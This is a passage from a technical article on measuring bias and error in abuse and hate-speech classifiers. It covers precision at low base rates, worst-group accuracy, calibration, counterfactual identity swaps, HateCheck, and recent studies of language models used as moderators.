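Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive. If 1% of 10,000 posts are abusive and a system catches 80% of the abuse, it flags 80 of the 100 abusive posts. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless posts, so its precision is 80/575, or about 14%. On 10,000 posts that all mention one group, the system might also catch 80 of 100 abusive posts but have a false-positive rate of 20%. It would then flag 1,980 harmless posts, and its precision would fall to 80/2,060, or about 4%.

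In general, if π is the share of posts that are abusive and TPR is the share of abusive posts caught,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Test sets usually contain far more abuse than a live site, so they make precision look much better than it will be in use. The middle row below uses the 11.7% of attacks in the combined Wikipedia data:

| Share of posts that are abusive | Precision with 5% false positives | Precision with 20% false positives |
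|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 80% |
| 11.7% | 68% | 35% |
| 1% | 14% | 4% |

For half of its flags to be right at 1% abuse, the system would need a false-positive rate of about 0.8%.

Comparing precision between groups can also hide unequal treatment. If 5% of the posts about the group were abusive instead of 1%, precision for those posts would be 17%, slightly better than the 14% for posts in general. The system would still flag harmless posts about the group four times as often as harmless posts in general.

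### Worst-group accuracy

One of the *WILDS* benchmarks uses about 450,000 comments from Civil Comments, labelled for toxicity and identity. Koh and colleagues divided the comments by news article, so no article appears in both the training and test sets. They chose eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Each identity has one group of toxic comments and one of non-toxic comments, and a comment that mentions several identities belongs to several of the 16 groups. A classifier's score is its lowest accuracy on any group. Accuracy is 1 minus the false-negative rate for toxic groups and 1 minus the false-positive rate for non-toxic groups.

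| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Toxic and non-toxic comments sampled equally | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 89.9% | 70.0% |

The model was DistilBERT. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives extra weight during training to the group with the highest loss. The training groups were toxic and non-toxic comments, each split by whether they mentioned Black people. About 11% of the comments are toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would have an average accuracy of about 89% but a worst-group accuracy of zero.

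Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally gained 13.2 points without using identity labels, compared with 14 for Group DRO, so most of the improvement had nothing to do with identity. The ordinarily trained classifier missed too many toxic comments, including about 43% of those that mention other religions, and balancing the labels made it flag more comments.

Differences between the identities remained. The next table gives error rates for a model that Koh and colleagues trained with Group DRO to balance toxic and non-toxic comments. The shares of toxic comments and the precision are calculated using their group sizes.

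| Comments that mention | Share toxic | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 27.8% | 20.4% | 57% |
| White | 28% | 26.6% | 21.2% | 54% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 24.0% | 26.3% | 54% |
| Muslim | 23% | 19.3% | 27.9% | 53% |
| Male | 15% | 11.6% | 24.9% | 54% |
| Other religions | 15% | 12.6% | 28.0% | 50% |
| Female | 14% | 10.0% | 26.3% | 54% |
| Christian | 9% | 7.4% | 30.8% | 49% |

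The model flagged harmless comments that mention Black people nearly four times as often as harmless comments that mention Christians. But a moderator who saw only flagged comments would find about half of them toxic whichever group they mentioned, and would have no reason to suspect a problem. If a classifier has the same precision and catches the same share of abuse for two groups, its false-positive rate for each group is proportional to the ratio of abusive to harmless comments. Here that ratio is 4.4 times as high for comments that mention Black people as for comments that mention Christians.

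When Koh and colleagues included mentions of Black people in the training groups, accuracy improved slightly on those comments but fell for some other groups, such as non-toxic LGBTQ comments. Using all 512 combinations of label and identities as training groups gave similar results to the other Group DRO models.

Results have improved little since 2021. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 59.0% for BERT with ordinary training and 55.7% for RoBERTa, which had more extensive pretraining. The paper's best remedy raised both to about 72%. A language model proposed text patterns that might act as shortcuts, and the researchers kept those that were correlated with the label and whose removal changed the classifier's predictions. They then retrained only the classifier's last layer on data balanced for these patterns. This worked about as well as an earlier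 version that used hand-labelled identities (70.1%). *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 58.6% for ordinary training, 69.0% for Group DRO and 72.9% for the best of twelve methods. Some higher figures elsewhere may not be comparable, because researchers sometimes use only four groups. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, divides comments by whether they are toxic and whether they mention any identity.

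*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that larger pretrained models improved worst-group accuracy when researchers balanced the classes suitably. Without suitable balancing, larger models did no better or did worse, most severely on Civil Comments. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues had already found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) that balancing classes and groups could match specialised training methods.

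Part of what these methods do is equivalent to moving the threshold. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) multiplied each class's score from an ordinary classifier by its own constant, which with two classes is the same as changing the threshold. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, this raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 82.8% without retraining. Retraining with group DRO reached 88.4%, a gain of 5.6 percentage points over the adjusted classifier, compared with 53.9 over the unadjusted one.

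The reverse can happen too. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), a threshold-adjustment method lost 13.3 points of worst-group accuracy, but only 3.2 points when the researchers averaged each group's accuracy on positive and negative cases. Ravuru and Srivastava saw a similar trade-off on Civil Comments. One of their classifiers had lower worst-group accuracy than a competing classifier (66.0% against 69.3%). It was less accurate on all eight toxic groups but more accurate on all eight non-toxic ones, so a site that prioritises not silencing harmless comments might prefer it.

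Worst-group accuracy treats a missed insult and a wrongly flagged comment as equally serious, and it covers only the groups chosen for the evaluation. When *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) added groups for pairs of identities, such as Black and female, bringing the total to 72, every method's worst-group accuracy fell. Low accuracy on a group is not always caused by the classifier, since Koh and colleagues note that raters may disagree more about comments on some groups than on others.

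### Calibration and selective prediction

If a score is calibrated, about 80% of the posts that score 0.8 are abusive. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

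ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

If a system makes 100 decisions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70 right, its calibration error is 0.2.

A classifier can be calibrated overall but not for a particular group. For example, a classifier might give 1,000 posts a score of 0.8. Of these, 900 don't mention the group, and 82% of them are abusive. The other 100 mention it, and 62% of them are abusive. Overall, 80% of the posts are abusive, which matches the score, but the score overstates the risk for posts that mention the group by 18 percentage points.

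*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* describes a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Its AUC was higher for African American patients than for white patients, but its calibration was poor for African American patients and almost perfect for white patients. The public dataset contains too few African American patients who died to show whether this holds more widely. Good calibration is not enough either, because a model that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat.

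Calibration matters most near the threshold. A site that wants to remove only posts more than 90% likely to be abusive will remove many it meant to keep if it sets the threshold at 0.9 and posts with that score are abusive only 60% of the time. Whether posts scoring 0.2 are abusive 10% or 30% of the time matters little, because both rates are far below 90%.

Many sites let the system decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a moderator, an approach researchers call selective prediction. Coverage is the share of posts that the system decides itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those posts. The area under the curve of risk against coverage (AURC) is lower when the system is more confident in its correct decisions than in its mistakes. Human review helps less when a system makes high-confidence errors about a group, because those posts never reach a moderator. Koh and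 colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Jones and colleagues that letting a classifier abstain can worsen its results on minority groups.

### Language models as moderators

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, September 2026) is a benchmark that applies these measures to language models acting as moderators. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven existing safety benchmarks and asked each model to either flag each item or leave it alone. About half the items were harmful. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen answer. One of the seven benchmarks, ToxiGen, contains toxic and harmless statements about social groups.

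| Model | False alarms, all sources | Misses, all sources | False alarms, ToxiGen | Misses, ToxiGen | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 94% | 1% | 0.368 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 61% | 0% | 0.197 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 33% | 2% | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 19% | 5% | 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 12% | 28% | 0.195 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 1% | 72% | 0.127 |

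One harmless ToxiGen item begins "coming out to my parents was the hardest thing i ever had to do" and goes on to call the experience freeing. Llama and Mistral flagged it; Gemma did not. Early Wikipedia classifiers made the same kind of mistake with "I am a gay man", although Llama and Mistral are far more capable and were not trained on those Wikipedia comments. OLMo made the opposite mistake when it failed to flag "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur.

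All six models were overconfident, but their calibration error is a poor guide to how they moderate. OLMo had almost the lowest calibration error in the table, yet it missed more than half of the harmful items. Llama's calibration error was only 0.03 on harmful items but 0.73 on harmless ones, because it flagged most of the harmless items with high confidence.

Hu corrected much of the overconfidence by temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each answer by a constant fitted on separate data. The constant for Gemma was about 6, which turns a confidence of 99% into about 68%. Calibration errors fell to between a third and a sixth of their original size. But scaling does not change which answer a model gives or the order of its confidence scores, so the false alarms, misses and AURC stayed the same. When each model classified only the half of the items it was most confident about,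 Gemma's error rate fell from 17% to 8%, but OLMo's only from 32% to 25%.

Hu also tested four guards, models built specifically for moderation, on six of the seven sources. The last column is calculated from the error rates and shows what precision would be if 1% of posts were harmful:

| System | False alarms | Misses | Calibration error | AURC | Precision at 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
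| General models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 | 12% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 | 6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 | 12% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 | 4% |

The guards raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated than the average general model, but two of them missed far more harmful content. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of the content it missed was outside that policy. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names. Precision on a real site would probably be higher than in the table, because some of the harmless items come from a benchmark designed to provoke false alarms.

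Hu compares the models by a cost that combines false alarms and misses, weighted by how common harmful content is. OLMo has the lowest cost of the models when at most 5% of content is harmful. But if a false alarm and a miss count equally, a system that never flagged anything would have an even lower cost. With 5% harmful content, its cost would be 0.05, compared with about 0.12 for OLMo. A ranking by cost is useful only if the weight given to a miss reflects the site's reasons for moderating.

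The error rates also depend on details of the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Llama's false-alarm rate on one benchmark fell from 97% to 33%. On a set of moral judgements, OLMo's false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. Changing the prompt may therefore unintentionally change a site's effective threshold. The models in the main comparison are much smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026. Hu does not break the errors down by identity group, so the results do not show which groups the false alarms affect most.

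### The search for a better summary than AUC

AUC does not measure performance at any particular threshold, and researchers disagree about what should replace or accompany it. In *Schroedinger's Threshold*, Opitz (2024) tested how well AUC predicts accuracy once a user has to choose a threshold, using eleven systems and nine datasets. The systems detected whether generated text is faithful to its source, not whether it is abusive. For each dataset, Opitz used the other eight to convert a system's scores into decisions, as a user with no labelled data from the new source would have to do.

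The average AUC was 0.739 and the average accuracy was 64.0%, but the gap means little by itself because the two measures are on different scales. The rankings are better evidence that a higher AUC doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. The system with the highest average AUC came second on accuracy, and the system that came third on AUC had the highest accuracy. On one dataset, a system had an AUC of 0.772 but an accuracy of only 21.3%. It ranked the texts fairly well, but the threshold that suited the other datasets was badly wrong for this one. The same could happen to an abuse classifier when a site applies a threshold set on general discussion to posts about one group.

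Accuracy can also mislead, as Opitz's results show. On another dataset, a system with an AUC of 0.493, no better than chance, came second with an accuracy of 89.8%. Three other systems had exactly the same accuracy, which suggests that all four gave nearly every text the same label.

The area under the precision-recall curve is a common alternative, but it can favour groups with more positive cases. McDermott and colleagues trace this to the weight the measure gives to the top of the ranking. Suppose an abusive comment scores just below a harmless one, with no other comment between them. Swapping the two raises AUC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, which is 1/12 in the first section's example of seven comments. The area under the precision-recall curve rises more if the pair is near the top, where groups with more abuse have more of their comments. McDermott and colleagues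 prove that if the scores are calibrated for one group and its share of positive cases approaches zero, the swap that raises this area most is almost certain to be within the other group.

A simulation of two groups, with positive rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly selected small random changes to the ranking. Selecting by AUC improved the AUC of both groups, while selecting by precision-recall area lowered the AUC of the group with fewer positive cases. On four real datasets, the effect appeared where the groups' positive rates differed most, with mixed results elsewhere. None of the datasets contained text, so the size of the effect for abuse classifiers is unknown. A site may also want the extra weight that precision-recall area gives to the top of the ranking, for example if its moderators have time to read only the highest-scoring posts and the groups do not differ much.

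*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* makes a more basic criticism of AUC by proving that it is an average of accuracies. The theorem applies to calibrated scores, with the data reweighted so that half of the cases are positive. Each score t in the reweighted data corresponds to a hypothetical population in which the share of positive cases is 1 − t. For each population, the scores are adjusted to that share by Bayes' rule, and accuracy is measured at a threshold of 0.5. AUC is the average of these accuracies. Because the scores are calibrated, their average in the balanced data is one half, and so is the average share of positive cases in the hypothetical populations. For abuse detection, AUC therefore averages accuracy over populations in which, on average, half of the posts are abusive, whereas the share on a real site may be 1%.

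The paper instead proposes letting users choose the range of positive shares to average over. A hospital that expects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 patients to have a disease would average performance over that range, with a chosen weight for each kind of error. A site could do the same with plausible rates of abuse. The calculation treats the scores as probabilities, so poor calibration lowers the result. But the result would be an average over all posts, so a site would have to repeat the calculation for each group.

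### How many examples a group comparison needs

Error rates for small groups are uncertain. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated how many labelled examples it takes to show that two groups' error rates differ, using Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. If δ is the observed gap, the number of examples n must satisfy

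n > (2σ² + 2Cδ / 3γ) × ln(2 / (1 − ρ)) / δ².

C is the largest possible penalty for an error, γ is the smaller group's share of the examples, σ² is the variance of each example's contribution to the gap, and ρ is the required confidence. With C = 1, two groups of equal size, 95% confidence and the largest possible variance (σ² = 4), a gap of 5 percentage points requires 11,903 examples. Ethayarajh compared this with WinoBias, which tests whether systems rely on gender stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun refers to. WinoBias was then the largest dataset of its kind, but its 3,160 examples could establish only gaps of 9.75 points or more.

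These numbers are conservative because they assume the largest possible variance. If both groups have error rates of around 10%, the variance is about 0.4 times that maximum, and the same formula gives about 1,300 examples. But false-positive rates depend only on harmless posts and false-negative rates only on abusive ones, and abusive posts about a small group are very scarce. If two groups have false-negative rates of around 20%, the usual normal approximation requires about 490 abusive posts about each group for the 95% interval around an observed gap of 5 points to exclude zero. If 2% of posts mention a group and 1% of those are abusive, only one random post in 5,000 is an abusive post about that group, so finding 490 would mean labelling about 2.5 million posts.

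Few test sets have enough comments per group to measure error rates precisely. In *Safety-Flag*, Gemma's false-alarm rate of 33% on ToxiGen comes from 100 harmless items, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Worst-group accuracy is also biased, because the lowest of 16 uncertain estimates tends to fall below the true lowest value. Koh and colleagues tripled the size of the original test set and merged small identities so that each group had at least 500 comments. They placed Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist identities in "other religions" and transgender people in "LGBTQ". The error rates for the merged groups are more reliable, but they can't show whether the classifier treats the identities within a group differently, such as comments about Jews and comments about Hindus.

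## Changing only the identity in a sentence

Comments about one group differ from comments about another in topic, length and tone, so a gap in error rates may have little to do with the group itself. A counterfactual test removes these differences by comparing a sentence with a copy in which only the group mentioned is different. It also eases the shortage of examples, because researchers can write a copy for every group.

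### How the test works

The tester takes a sentence, such as "Some people are gay", and swaps the identity term to get "Some people are straight". Somebody checks that the correct label is the same for both (here, both are harmless), and the tester then compares their scores. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, did this with a network trained on Wikipedia comments, which scored the first sentence 0.98 and the second 0.02. AUC only compares harmless texts with abusive ones, so it never compares these two sentences.

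Their measure, the counterfactual token fairness gap, is the average change in score over all the swapped versions of a text:

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all swapped versions x′,

where f is the classifier's score. The gap for a dataset is the average over all texts that contain an identity term. The same network scored "Some people are Jewish" at 0.28, the "Muslim" version at 0.46 and the "Christian" version at 0.04. Over these five sentences, the gap is 0.78 for the "gay" sentence and 0.42 for the "straight" one, even though 0.02 is a sensible score for the latter. A large gap means that the scores vary with the identity term, but it does not show which scores are wrong or in which direction.

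### Training a classifier to ignore the swap

Garg and colleagues tried three remedies. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so the network knows that a comment mentions a group but not which one. Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with swapped terms and unchanged labels. Logit pairing adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|.

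Here g is the logit, the network's raw output before conversion to a score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They used 160,000 Wikipedia comments for training and averaged ten runs of each method. They measured the gap on template sentences and on short comments from another forum, where identity terms were more common. They also left some terms out of the remedies to see whether the effect would carry over:

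| Training | Harmless comments | Harmless templates | Toxic templates | Harmless comments, left-out terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.061 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

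These differences hardly show in the AUC on the Wikipedia test set, which stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. For the left-out terms, even the best method removed only about a sixth of the gap.

A small gap does not make the scores right, as the example sentences show:

| Training | "gay" | "straight" | "Jewish" | "Muslim" | "Christian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
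| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary network flags one of these harmless sentences and the blind network flags four. The blind network had learned to treat the placeholder as a sign of toxicity, so it treated every replaced term the same way. It did not flag the sentence containing "Christian" because that was one of the left-out terms, so the placeholder did not replace it.

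Among comments that mention an identity, the remedies that shrank the gaps helped the networks recognise more of the harmless comments at a threshold of 0.5 but made them catch fewer of the toxic ones. With λ = 5, the average difference between two identity terms in the share of harmless comments passed fell from 0.084 to 0.041, but the difference in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 0.082 to 0.112. *Replication of Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, a student project, found the same general trends, although logit pairing did worse than in the original and augmentation did better.

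### Swaps that change the meaning

Sometimes changing the identity term also changes the correct label. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. "Black power" and "white power" are another example. Other swaps produce nonsense because the term has a second meaning, as "straight" does in "a straight line". Some sentences need more than one change, as when "Christians go to church" becomes "Jews go to temple".

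Garg's team expected asymmetric pairs to be rarer among harmless comments, so they measured toxic comments separately. The ordinary network's gap was 0.241 on real toxic comments and 0.061 on toxic templates, where the rest of the sentence determines the label. Some of the larger gap may be correct behaviour, because changing the identity in a real comment can change whether it is toxic.

The researchers also tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments, so that the network could still tell asymmetric pairs apart. This failed because training made the network's internal representations of the identity terms nearly identical, and the gap on toxic comments still fell to 0.029. The ordinary network caught 83 toxic comments that the λ = 5 version missed, and the λ = 5 version caught 20 that the ordinary network missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric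 counterfactual, and none of the 20 did. About a third of the newly missed comments therefore depended on which group they mentioned, and the other 56 need another explanation.

### Matched sentences and whole groups

A classifier can give matched sentences the same result and still make more errors on comments about one group. Suppose it flags every harmless comment about headscarves. Swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" in those comments changes nothing, so the gap between matched sentences is zero, but most of the false positives will be comments about Muslims. Conversely, if the test data mention gay people only in discussions of marriage, a classifier may get all of those comments right and have the same error rates for every group, yet flag harmless comments about gay people in any other discussion.

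Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, call the two approaches counterfactual fairness and group fairness. They collected 26 measures of bias from 146 papers and showed that 22 are versions of three basic comparisons: between pairs of groups, between each group and a background, or among all groups at once. The gap that Garg's team used has the original sentence as its background. The BPSN and BNSP AUCs are among the four that do not fit, because they use different kinds of example for the group and the background.

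All six counterfactual measures among the 22 use the model's scores, whereas 13 of the 16 group measures use its decisions. A counterfactual test and a group comparison may therefore disagree because the first counts small changes in score and the second counts only changes that cross the threshold. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend reporting at least one counterfactual and one group measure, giving results for each group, and including a signed measure, which shows the direction of the bias. This advice does not depend on the task, although their own experiments were on sentiment analysis and finding names in text. In one experiment, the false-negative rate showed a clear bias for sentences with terms such as "cis", while the false-positive rate showed none.

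### Rewriting the whole comment

Word swaps work best on short sentences. A real comment may refer to a group several times, or only indirectly. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) asked a language model with 137 billion parameters to rewrite harmless comments from Civil Comments, with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". In one rewrite, a comment about Muslim women and headscarves became a comment about Jewish men and yarmulkes. Replacing only "Muslim" with "Jewish" would have left the headscarves in the comment.

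The model produced up to 16 versions of each comment. Automatic filters picked one, and three of the researchers judged whether it was fluent, no longer mentioned the group, kept the same label and stayed close to the original meaning. For comments about Islam, 62% of the rewrites passed, compared with 84.5% of word swaps and 33% of comments with the identity terms deleted. For comments about Judaism, sexual orientation and transgender people, rewrites and swaps did about equally well. Swaps have trouble with these comments because people rarely name the majority. "Cisgender athletes" is grammatical, but it still brings transgender athletes to mind, since most writers would just say "athletes".

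Fryer and colleagues then scored the successful pairs with Perspective. In the main sample of comments about Islam, the average toxicity score fell by 0.15 after a rewrite, by 0.17 after deletion and by only 0.08 after a swap. They broke down a second set of results by topic:

| Original comment about | Average change after a rewrite (pairs) | Average change after a word swap (pairs) |
|---|---|---|
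| Sexual orientation | −0.25 (48) | −0.28 (10) |
| Transgender people | −0.10 (36) | −0.15 (7) |
| Judaism | −0.11 (48) | −0.04 (10) |
| Islam | −0.15 (55) | −0.05 (16) |

The swaps replaced Islam and Judaism with Christianity, so both versions were about religion. If Perspective raised its score for any mention of religion, a swap would change the score little, while a rewrite that removed religion would lower it. Fryer and colleagues interpret the difference this way, but the samples are very small, and each method's average covers only the comments it changed successfully. A rewrite also alters more words than a swap, so it is harder to attribute the change in score to the identity alone.

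### HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) combined identity swaps with changes that reverse the label. They interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research, and listed 59 things a detector should be able to do. They kept 29 and wrote a separate test for each. Eighteen tests cover hateful texts, including threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven cover harmless texts that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants", which differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word. These contrasts matter because a classifier that gave every sentence the same score would pass any identity-swap test.

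Most cases come from templates filled in with one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators labelled each of the 3,901 draft cases. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped that case and every other case from the same template. This left 3,728 cases.

They tested four systems. Two were copies of BERT trained on different collections of tweets, one by Davidson and colleagues and one by Founta and colleagues. The others were Perspective's "identity attack" score, with a threshold of 0.5, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. The table gives accuracy on 421 cases per group that differ only in the group named:

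| Group | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |

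The two BERT models had almost the same F1 on held-out tweets from their own datasets (70.8 and 70.3), but their scores on cases about disabled people differed by 34 points.

Perspective treated the groups almost equally, but that does not show it can tell hateful cases from harmless ones. Of the 421 cases per group, 325 are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would be 77% accurate for every group. Perspective correctly classified only 3.8% of harmless negations, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and 15.6% of posts that quoted hate to condemn it. SiftNinja was 23% accurate for women, the same as a program that never flagged anything. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness, not that it is strong in general.

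Accuracy does not measure score changes that do not cross the threshold. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, measured these changes using 333 HateCheck templates. For each template, they subtracted the median of the seven groups' scores from each group's score, then averaged the results by group. All the models they tested, including Perspective and two sizes of Llama Guard 3, gave higher scores when a sentence mentioned gay people, Black people or Muslims, and lower scores when it mentioned women or disabled people. The largest shift, 33.9 percentage points upwards for Black people, came from ToxDect-roberta, whose developers had tried to reduce bias.

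These shifts are relative to the median group, so they do not show which group's scores are right. To see their effect on decisions, Jin and colleagues turned to the test cases from *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), which a language model wrote to be more varied and natural than templates. Perspective caught the smallest shares of hate against disabled people, immigrants and women. ToxDect did badly on the same three groups and on trans people, and the larger Llama Guard was weakest on immigrants and women:

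| Group | Perspective | ToxDect-roberta | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62% | 25% | 83% |
| Trans people | 85% | 35% | 95% |
| Gay people | 95% | 81% | 99% |
| Black people | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Disabled people | 55% | 23% | 93% |
| Muslims | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Immigrants | 58% | 36% | 79% |

The sentences in this set differ from group to group, so identity may not be the only cause of the gaps. But when Jin and colleagues subtracted each group's average shift from Perspective's scores, the share of hate against women that Perspective caught rose from 62% to 78%, while precision fell only from 98% to 95%. The shift therefore accounted for a good part of the hate against women that Perspective had missed. The same correction did little for ToxDect and Llama Guard, whose scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1.

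The direction of a bias depends on the training data. The networks in Park and colleagues' template test, which were trained on tweets about sexism, tended to wrongly flag sentences that mention women, whereas these models tend to miss hate against women.

### Four language models in 2026

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) ran HateCheck on four language models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four come from Chinese developers and are cheap enough to use for labelling large collections of text. The models labelled each case as hateful or non-hateful and gave their confidence and a short reason.

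For the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups, they calculated each group's excess error:

Δ(g) = (1/n) Σₜ [e(t, g) − ⅙ Σₕ e(t, h)].

Here e(t, g) is 1 if the model misclassifies template t for group g and 0 otherwise. The inner sum covers the other six groups, and n is the number of templates. An error only for women adds 1 to the total for women, an error for every group adds nothing, and an error only for Muslims subtracts a sixth from the total for women. Wang and Song calculated this separately for the 325 hateful templates, where an error is a miss, and the 96 non-hateful ones, where it is a false positive.

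| Model | Balanced accuracy, all cases | Hateful templates where the verdict depends on the group | Excess misses for women (points) | Excess misses for immigrants (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 | −0.2 |

All four models exceeded 0.95, far above the systems of 2020, but Hy4 and DeepSeek missed hateful statements about women markedly more often than the same statements about other groups. The 95% intervals for this gap are 5.4 to 11.2 points for Hy4 and 2.3 to 6.6 for DeepSeek. GLM's gap is smaller, but its interval also excludes zero. MiniMax has the lowest balanced accuracy, but its results differ least between groups.

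The extra misses barely lower balanced accuracy because they are a small share of the suite's 2,563 hateful cases. Hy4's 8.3 points correspond to about 27 of the 325 templates. Without those misses, its balanced accuracy would rise only from 0.959 to about 0.964.

Wang and Song report AUCs between 0.778 and 0.925 for the three models they list. These measure how well a model's stated confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes. The study does not report an AUC for separating hateful from non-hateful text, and such an AUC, if based on graded scores, could differ from the balanced accuracy.

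#### The models' reasons

Wang and Song compared models' explanations for missing a statement about women with their explanations for flagging the same statement about other groups. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" non-hateful, with the explanation that it was "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". It labelled the version about trans people hateful, with the explanation that the statement targeted them as a group. In 22 of the 30 templates compared for Hy4, the explanation for the version about women described the statement as personal or as not targeting a group, while the explanation for at least one other group cited protected status. The same contrast appeared in 9 of 16 templates for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM.

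These counts are approximate because a program searched the reasons for set phrases. A model's stated reason may also not be what produced its verdict, and Wang and Song treat the reasons only as the criteria that the model presents to a reader. Still, the contrast helps explain which sentences are misclassified. "I really am just going to murder that woman" could be about one person whom the speaker happens to call a woman, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the identity. The swap may therefore change the meaning of such sentences, although HateCheck's annotators accepted the label "hateful" for both versions. This does not explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening".

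#### Adding a definition

A definition of hate speech should help if the models were merely unsure what counts as hate speech. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition did not close the gap, though the intervals are wide enough that it may have narrowed it.

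The definition had an unintended effect on another group, immigrants. It lists national or ethnic origin but not immigration, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In 13 cases that Hy4 had previously caught, its output gave the reason that immigrants were not on the list.

#### False positives and the mix of test items

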